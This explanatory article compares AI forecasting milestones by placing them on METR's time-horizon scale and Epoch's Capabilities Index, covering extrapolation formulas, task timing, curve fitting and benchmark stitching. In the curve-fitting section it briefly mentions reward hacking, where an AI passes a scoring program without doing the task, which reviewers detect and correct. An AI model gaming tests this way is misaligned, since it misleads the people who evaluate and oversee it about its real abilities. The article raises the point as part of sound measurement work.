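# Placing AGI, superhuman coding and automation milestones on one capability scale

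## Milestones, metrics and thresholds

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a date by which AI will reach some level of ability, called a milestone. Forecasters have chosen very different milestones, such as AI that takes over all the programming at an AI company, AI that does the company's research, and AI that matches human experts at every kind of intellectual work. One way to compare these forecasts is to place the milestones on a single numerical scale and estimate how fast AI is moving along it and when it will reach each one. Forecasters most often use the time horizon, a scale introduced in 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

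Even precise forecasts can be hard to compare without a common scale. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), had a median of early 2032 for the full automation of coding, meaning he thought it as likely as not to have happened by then, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Around the same time, an aggregate of the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, according to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). AGI roughly means AI that can do almost everything, including coding, yet its date is earlier. The people on those sites may have expected much faster progress than Lifland did, or their questions may have set a lower bar for "AGI" than he set for coding, but the two dates alone are not enough to tell which.

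The wording of a milestone can change its forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, argues that "AGI" stopped being a useful term as early as 2022, when ChatGPT proved general in a meaningful way but fell short of human level in most ways. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term in its technical work and forecasts narrower milestones instead.

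### The milestones

**One-month AI** is AI with a 50% time horizon of one month, counted as 167 working hours. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extended the 2019–2025 trend and got a central estimate of mid-2029 for this milestone. Its threshold does not have to be guessed because it is defined as a point on the time-horizon scale. It is less clear what such an AI could do in the world. Kwa and colleagues tested only software and research tasks, though they could not rule out that AI with a one-month horizon would transform society even at 50% reliability.

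**Superhuman coder (SC)** is a milestone from the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a company as having an SC when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 such agents. Coding includes implementing experiments in any researcher's specialty, but not devising or ranking them. An AI that could solve every coding problem would still not qualify if it were too slow or too expensive. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed a median of four extra months to make such an AI fast and cheap enough.

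**Automated Coder (AC)** requires less efficiency, and the AI Futures Project made it its main coding milestone in December 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In the more exact version used in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, an AC running on 5% of the company's computing power, with no human coders, keeps the company's project moving as fast as human coders would without AI. Both versions compare AI alone with people alone, so an AC could arrive while engineers still had something useful to add. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

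**Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** adds research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and directions to pursue, to coding ability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Formally, the AI must qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the company's computing power, match the research taste of a staff whose every member is as good as the top researcher. The original *AI 2027* work also required a SAR to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the best researchers, so SAR dates given in April 2025 and November 2026 refer to different thresholds.

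**Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Under the AI Futures Project's test, a TED-AI given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs at the same time, using half of the country's AI computing power. The AI Futures Project used "AGI" to mean TED-AI when it plotted its changing forecasts in April 2026. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

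**99% automation of AI research** is the point at which AI can do 99% of AI research and development tasks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) calls the fraction of tasks AI can do *f*. In the model, *f* approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the milestone is set at 99%. People do only the remaining tasks, so once AI does its share much faster than they could, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2 when *f* is 50% and 100 when *f* is 99%. METR put *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026. The model does not distinguish coding from research taste, so its 2032 median does not match AC or SAR exactly.

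### From a trend to a date

The AI researcher Richard Ngo contributed much to the idea of grading AI by the length of tasks. He argued in 2023 that treating AGI as a single threshold made less sense as AI came closer to it. He proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* per task. A one-second AGI would beat them at quick trivia and recognizing objects, a one-hour AGI at exams and most office tasks, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or making new scientific discoveries. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

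Kwa and colleagues, who credit Ngo, turned a similar idea into a narrower one that they could measure. Ngo's *t* covers most cognitive tasks, while a time horizon covers only the tasks in the test set, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. Kwa and colleagues therefore warn that AI with a one-month horizon on software is not the same as a one-month AGI.

To get a date from such a scale, a forecaster needs a metric, the best AI's current score on it, a growth curve for that score, and a threshold for each milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic set out each of these in April 2025. They used METR's 80% time horizon as the metric and 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as its current value. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 4.5 months, and each gave at least a 40% probability that every doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. For the threshold,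 the horizon at which AI would be an SC, Jurkovic's median estimate was a month and a half and Lifland's was ten years.

In the simplest case the doubling time stays constant. Let *H* be the present horizon, *D* the doubling time and *T* the threshold. After *t* months the horizon is *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting that equal to *T* and solving for *t* gives the crossing date:

date = today + *D* × log₂(*T*/*H*)

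The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present horizon and the threshold, and multiplying by *D* converts that number into months. The same reasoning works for other metrics. If a metric rises by a steady number of points a year, a forecaster would divide the remaining gap by the yearly gain. The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

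If the present horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, the trend reaches the 167-hour threshold for one-month AI in about 13.5 months, because 167/16 is about 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. If another milestone, such as AC, required a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the ratio would be 125, or about 7 doublings, and the wait would be about 28 months. Making the threshold twelve times as high therefore adds a little over a year.

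Sixteen hours is a convenient starting point because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks measurements above that length as unreliable with the task suite then in use. The newest figures, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, are higher. Citing that update to METR's results, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. With *H* = 40 hours and *D* = 3.6 months, the formula puts one-month AI a little over seven months after the update, in the summer of 2027, and a 2,000-hour horizon in the summer of 2028.

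Only *T* changes from one milestone to the next, which makes the method useful for comparing forecasts. If two people agree on *H*, *D* and the shape of the curve but give different dates for AC, they disagree about how long a task an AC must be able to handle, and they can argue about that directly.

### What the formula takes for granted

The forecast date is right only if capability has one dimension, the scale keeps its meaning beyond the measured range, and the forecaster knows both the threshold and the growth curve.

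A single horizon represents all of an AI's abilities, even though those abilities are uneven. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. They were fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen. If that gap stayed constant while every horizon doubled every four months, visual computer use would trail software by 21 to 27 months. This delay may not matter much for AC, but it matters a good deal for TED-AI, which has to match experts at virtually everything. Faisal reports a similar split in the November results, where models still perform worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

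Thresholds are mostly guesses. Human coders provide no obvious benchmark. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that a good coder can write both short and long programs, while a poor coder can write neither. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for AC from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the forecast date for AC about six months earlier. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to AC, and if none does, the formula has no value for *T*.

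The method also treats every doubling as an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from one month to two. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs by estimating from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it climbed fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian found this unevenness among tasks that AIs had attempted. A 2,000-hour threshold is fifty times the work-week horizon of November 2026, and forecasters have far less evidence for checking the scale over most of that range.

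Finally, a constant doubling time is a modeling assumption. The doubling time could lengthen if growth in computing power slows. It could shorten if AI speeds up AI research or acquires the planning and organizational skills that let people handle projects of any length. Forecasters disagree sharply about how much to allow for these effects. According to METR, changing the one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model that governs whether successive doublings get easier could move the arrival of AC from 2028 to 2049.

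## How METR's time horizon is measured

METR's time horizon is based on how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set and how often an AI succeeds at the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to human time. The 50% or 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses that success rate.

### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. Sixty-six of the 228 are single steps of software work that take a person seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of mostly programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people between about a minute and 30 hours. The remaining five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems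 to which METR assigns a fixed length of eight hours.

One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another task, which takes about an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast by writing custom code for graphics chips. Each task has to be a single connected piece of work. METR would still count a thousand one-hour math problems in a row as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up.

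A computer program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. When a task's raw score is continuous, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The tasks are scored automatically, which excludes work whose quality only a person can judge. They are also cleaner than most real work. None involves cooperating or competing with anyone, and a single mistake has serious consequences in only a few. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. The average task had about three, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Each additional factor was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. But AIs improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so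 messiness may affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Timing people

For most tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AIs. On the HCAST tasks, it paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people.

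A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. People's times on a task vary a great deal, and a few very slow attempts can pull up an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI performance better. METR estimates that ordinary averages would have made the task times about 25% longer.

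METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. It timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the horizons of the strongest AIs depend heavily on estimates. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry calculated that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, compared with a factor of about three for single timed attempts.

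METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long tasks take humans. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since some of the people who gave up would have needed the longest. Kwa and colleagues excluded these attempts because their pay scheme gave contractors an incentive to quit early and earn money more easily on other tasks. When the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to the contractors' own results, the human time horizon was only about an hour and a half, although contractors were paid for up to eight hours per task. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the AIs' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because errors of this kind shift old and new AIs' horizons by similar factors.

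How long a task takes a person also depends on how well they know the project. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real problems from one of METR's code repositories and gave them to the staff who maintained the code and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AIs' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so an hour on METR's scale is closer to an hour of work by a new hire or a freelancer than by someone who has been on the project for years.

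### Fitting the curve

METR runs each AI inside a scaffold, a program that lets it execute commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues made about eight independent runs per task, and METR has since used six. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which an AI satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and correct the scores of any runs where they find it.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones. If *t* is a task's human time, the AI's chance of success is

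*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

METR estimates two numbers for each AI. The first, *h*, is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half. The second, *β*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a family of similar tasks, so that large families do not dominate the result. In a family of nine, for example, each task gets a third of the normal weight.

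Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For an 80% success rate, 1/*p* − 1 is one quarter. If an AI has *h* = 4 hours and *β* = 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter of four hours, or one hour. With the same *h* but a shallower curve, *β* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

| Human time of task | Chance of success, *β* = 1 | Chance of success, *β* = 0.6 |
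|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |

METR fits a separate curve to each AI and uses release dates only to plot the results. The exponential trend across successive AIs is therefore an empirical finding, not an assumption built into the curves.

METR estimates the uncertainty by repeating the fit thousands of times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. The intervals are wide for AIs whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks, because the suite has few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR put at about 12 hours.

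The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. With the move to Time Horizon 1.1, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because newer AIs' horizons rose and older ones' fell, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The shorter doubling time affects a forecast more than the revision of any single horizon, since it makes every remaining doubling about a fifth shorter.

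### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for a task, not the time an AI can work unattended. According to METR, AIs are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI could also run for a whole day on a task and fail.

An AI with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many tasks, then, trying again would not help. An employer might rely on the AI for the tasks it can do, but would have to check everything until they knew which tasks those were.

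How useful such an AI is depends on how serious its failures are. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are dangerous or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that people can hand over. The AI may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

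### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

How long a task takes a human only partly predicts how hard it is for an AI. An AI fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, so its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is therefore much shorter than the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5 fits that pattern, with original METR figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, a factor of ten.

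A milestone's threshold therefore has to include a reliability level. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% and 80% horizons double at nearly the same rate, so the 80% horizon reaches any given length after a roughly constant delay. A tenfold gap between the two horizons is about 3.3 doublings. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, an AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability about a year after reaching it at 50%. With a fivefold gap, the delay would be about eight months.

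The 80% horizon is also less reliable than it looks, because METR does not measure it separately. METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so results on tasks of one length can change the horizon at another. METR showed this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. With *β* free to vary, a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

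Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the human task times probably bias the published 50% horizons upward and the 80% horizons downward. METR's figures may therefore exaggerate the gap between the two horizons, and a forecaster who starts from the 80% horizon may be starting too low.

A 99% horizon would suit many real jobs better, but METR cannot measure one with its current tasks. METR estimates that it would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, and almost none could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect AI would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

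### Whether each doubling is the same step

METR's curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. The October 2026 study by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found evidence against this assumption, since difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes.

For a good baseline, they first chose a version of METR's method that Barry had tried at METR, in which all AIs share a single slope *β* and differ only in *h*. METR's usual method estimates a slope for each AI, and with so few tasks, much of the variation between slopes is noise. The shared slope predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. It also makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every AI. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours and an 80% horizon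 of a little over an hour and a half, a ratio of about five instead of ten.

Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. In their simpler model, the chance *p* that an AI succeeds on a task of human time *t* follows

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*)

*α* is the AI's ability, *β* is the shared slope, and *f* is the spline, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. The only restriction on its shape is that longer tasks cannot be easier on average. If *f* is a straight line, the formula reduces to the shared-slope version of METR's method. All 26 AIs share one *f*, so it is fitted to far more data than a separate spline for each AI would be. Barry had tried separate splines, but they did no better than the shared-slope line.

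Their fuller model uses item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each task's difficulty is made up of the value that *f* gives for its length, an amount shared with similar tasks, and an amount specific to that task. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs by one AI on one task to have the same result. In METR's data, 83% of these sets of runs are all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Six or eight runs on a task therefore provide much less information than the same number of independent runs would.

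Apart from the flat stretch, the fitted spline is close to a straight line. A flexible curve always fits the data it was built on at least as well as a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on results that had not been used to fit them. They divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted each model on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for every group. They kept each family whole so that no model was tested on near-copies of the tasks it was fitted on. They graded the predictions with four scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the other two scores assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting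 the tasks, and both of their models did better than the straight line on all 12 resulting measures.

Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual AIs, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, so the case for the spline depends on pooling them. The three methods give nearly the same curve for the strongest AIs, so the correction hardly changes the starting point of a forecast made today, though it matters more for interpreting the past trend.

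When task difficulty barely rises with the time humans need, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. In that case, an AI that can do half of the 4-minute tasks can already do almost half of the 15-minute ones. In Nguyen and Fithian's results, the AI with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better on tasks of any length than the one with a 4-minute horizon, although its horizon was nearly four times as long. Elsewhere on the scale, the same multiple corresponded to a much larger difference in ability, so equal multiples of the horizon are not always equal steps in capability.

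Nguyen and Fithian do not establish why the stretch is flat, but the way people spent their time on short tasks may be part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of people at work and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that overhead varied from task to task for reasons unrelated to difficulty, human time would be a poor guide to difficulty in this range. The flat stretch would then be a feature of METR's tasks and might not appear in another set.

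Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' abilities, *α*, directly. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's chart, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons and lay closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line method seems in effect to have measured ability on its tasks and expressed it in minutes and hours. This makes the trend more credible, since a doubling of the published horizon has meant a fairly constant gain in ability. The times themselves are less reliable than the trend, because in the flat stretch they can be far from the length of task that an AI completes half the time.

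Forecasters need a scale with even steps to extrapolate a trend, and one with correct labels to set a threshold such as one month of human work. One scale can have both if the conversion from human time to difficulty is a straight line. Where the line bends, correcting the labels makes the steps uneven. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the line to stay straight for tasks longer than those METR has measured, and most milestones have thresholds in that range.

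## How composite indices are built and tied to time horizons

To extend the time horizon to longer tasks, researchers would have to time people on jobs that last weeks. A composite index, which needs no human times, combines AIs' scores on many existing benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number for each AI. The index forecasters use most is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Because an ECI score has no meaning by itself, forecasters usually convert it into a time horizon to use it for a milestone.

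### Stitching benchmarks together

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Weak AIs all score near 0% on it and strong ones near 100%, so it cannot separate the AIs within either group. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by linking benchmarks of different difficulty through the AIs that had taken more than one of them. Their model gives each AI a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The score it predicts for an AI on a benchmark is

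score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. An AI whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, so a small gain in capability takes an AI from failing most of them to passing most of them.

Suppose three benchmarks all have a slope of 1. A weaker AI scores 50% on the easy one and 27% on the medium one, while a stronger AI scores 73% on the medium one and 50% on the hard one. The 27% places the weaker AI one unit below the medium benchmark, and the 73% places the stronger AI one unit above it. The 50% scores put the easy benchmark level with the weaker AI and the hard benchmark level with the stronger one. The easy and hard benchmarks are therefore two units apart, although no AI has taken both. The formula also predicts that the weaker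 AI would score about 12% on the hard benchmark.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, and the benchmark scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues estimated all the unknowns together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 AIs on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of AI and benchmark, and they left out AIs with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The current ECI adds Bayesian statistics, which give each AI's ECI score a range of uncertainty. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the highest ECI score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166.

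One number can summarize many tests because AIs that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 overall and 0.68 between benchmarks from different subject areas.

Nobody sets ECI's weights by hand, but choosing which benchmarks to include has a similar effect. For example, a benchmark split into two halves of similar difficulty would count about twice as much. Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by randomly dropping benchmarks 100 times. Across these runs, the median yearly gain of the best AIs was 0.54 units, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64 (roughly 10 to 15 points on the ECI scale).

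### Why ECI has no value for AGI

The predicted scores depend only on the gap between *C* and *D*, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Benchmark results therefore cannot determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For ECI, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, an AI with an ECI of 160 is not twice as capable as one with 80, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

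Epoch AI had no ECI value for AGI and no score for humans when it launched the index in 2025. The index is fitted only to AIs' results, so it has no human reference point. Giving people the same benchmarks would only partly solve this, because some tests that people find trivial are hard for AIs, and a person's score would depend heavily on which tests they took. ECI also ignores speed and price, which are part of the definition of a superhuman coder.

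Even a well-chosen threshold in ECI points would need updating. Epoch refits the whole model when new results come in, so an AI's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

### Converting ECI into a time horizon

Ho and colleagues made their scale easier to interpret by comparing it with METR's time horizons. They took the AIs that had both a capability score and a horizon, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. With the horizon in minutes, the line is

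horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The fit between the index and METR's time horizons had an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The index did not include METR's tasks, so the fit was not circular. Single benchmarks usually predicted horizons less well, with a median *R*² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, did worse than guessing the average horizon.

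Under the formula, the horizon doubles with every ln 2 / 3.69, or about 0.19, units of capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on ECI, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points and one doubling about 4.5. At launch, Epoch gave a round figure of 5 points per doubling. The table applies the paper's formula to a few levels, with approximate ECI values.

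| Capability *C* | Approximate ECI | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 (GPT-4) | 125 | 4 minutes |
| 2.65 (GPT-5) | 150 | 3 hours |
| 3.10 | 161 | 16 hours |
| 3.74 | 176 | 167 hours (one-month AI) |
| 4.41 | 192 | 2,000 hours |

Ho and colleagues extrapolated capability to about 4.4 in October 2028 and gave the matching horizon as 17 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The 17 weeks are therefore probably weeks of round-the-clock time, not working weeks like METR's. Reading them as working weeks would make the forecast horizon about four times too short, an error of two doublings.

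The increase from 16 to 2,000 hours, the earlier example for AC, is about 7 doublings, or 35 ECI points at 5 points per doubling. Epoch AI estimated that the best AIs have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. At that rate, the increase would take about 2.3 years (35/15).

That is the same 28 months that a four-month doubling time gives directly, because 15 points a year at 5 points per doubling is one doubling every four months. ECI provides a separate check on the date only if its trend implies a different pace from the time horizon's own trend. The wait falls to 2.1 years if a doubling takes 4.5 points, and rises to 2.5 years if it takes 5 points and ECI grows at 14 points a year, Epoch's later estimate for the period since September 2024.

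The bigger uncertainty is whether the line stays straight beyond the horizons measured so far. When Epoch launched ECI, the longest horizon METR had measured was GPT-5's, at a little over two hours, and 2,000 hours is almost ten doublings above that. If the first of the seven doublings in the example took 5 points and each later one took 5% more than the one before, all seven would take 41 points and 2.7 years, compared with 30 points and two years if each took 5% fewer.

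The conversion also assumes that AI companies keep improving different skills in roughly the same proportions. ECI includes tests of mathematics, general knowledge and vision, while METR's tasks are mostly about software. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from their overall capability, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. If more companies concentrated on software, time horizons could double with a smaller rise in ECI. Concentrating on other skills could have the opposite effect.

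The scale is least certain at the top. Few AIs do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their model probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. High scores from more AIs would correct this, but a forecast has to start from the newest AIs, whose positions on the scale depend most on those benchmarks.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic computes its own version of ECI, AECI, and has published it in system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. AECI follows Epoch's method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page that summarizes one of these reports, the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

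In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who had worked with both METR and Epoch read the AECI scores off Anthropic's chart and fitted the logarithm of METR's horizons to them. For 50% horizons, *R*² was above 0.99. The line predicted the following horizons for two Anthropic models that METR had not yet measured:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
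| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

METR could not have confirmed the 40-hour figure at the time because its longest task took people 30 hours. The predicted 80% horizons were within the range of its tasks, so METR could test them.

An *R*² above 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because AECI scores and horizons have both risen steadily from one generation of AIs to the next, and any two quantities that do so will be strongly correlated. The close fit makes the line useful for the next model or two, but it is weak evidence about a horizon of 2,000 hours.

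The first AECI chart also had a labeling mistake, because two models shared a name. Anthropic gave the reference score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version that Epoch uses, and corrected this in the next system card. The two versions are about four points apart on Epoch's scale, so applying Epoch's conversion to the first chart could have given a time horizon that was off by most of a doubling.

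### An index with the threshold built in

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) first defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", then scores AIs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The score has ten components worth 10% each, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. The components come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from the results of many kinds of mental tests.

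GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 3 out of 10 for speed and zero for long-term memory storage.

This definition gives forecasters a threshold without a regression or an expert's guess, but only for one meaning of AGI. Its standard is a well-educated adult, which is much lower than TED-AI's standard of matching top specialists. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not directly predict automation. They treat AI that can do all of AI research by itself as a separate milestone, which could come before or after AGI, so forecasters cannot use the 100% mark to date AC or SAR.

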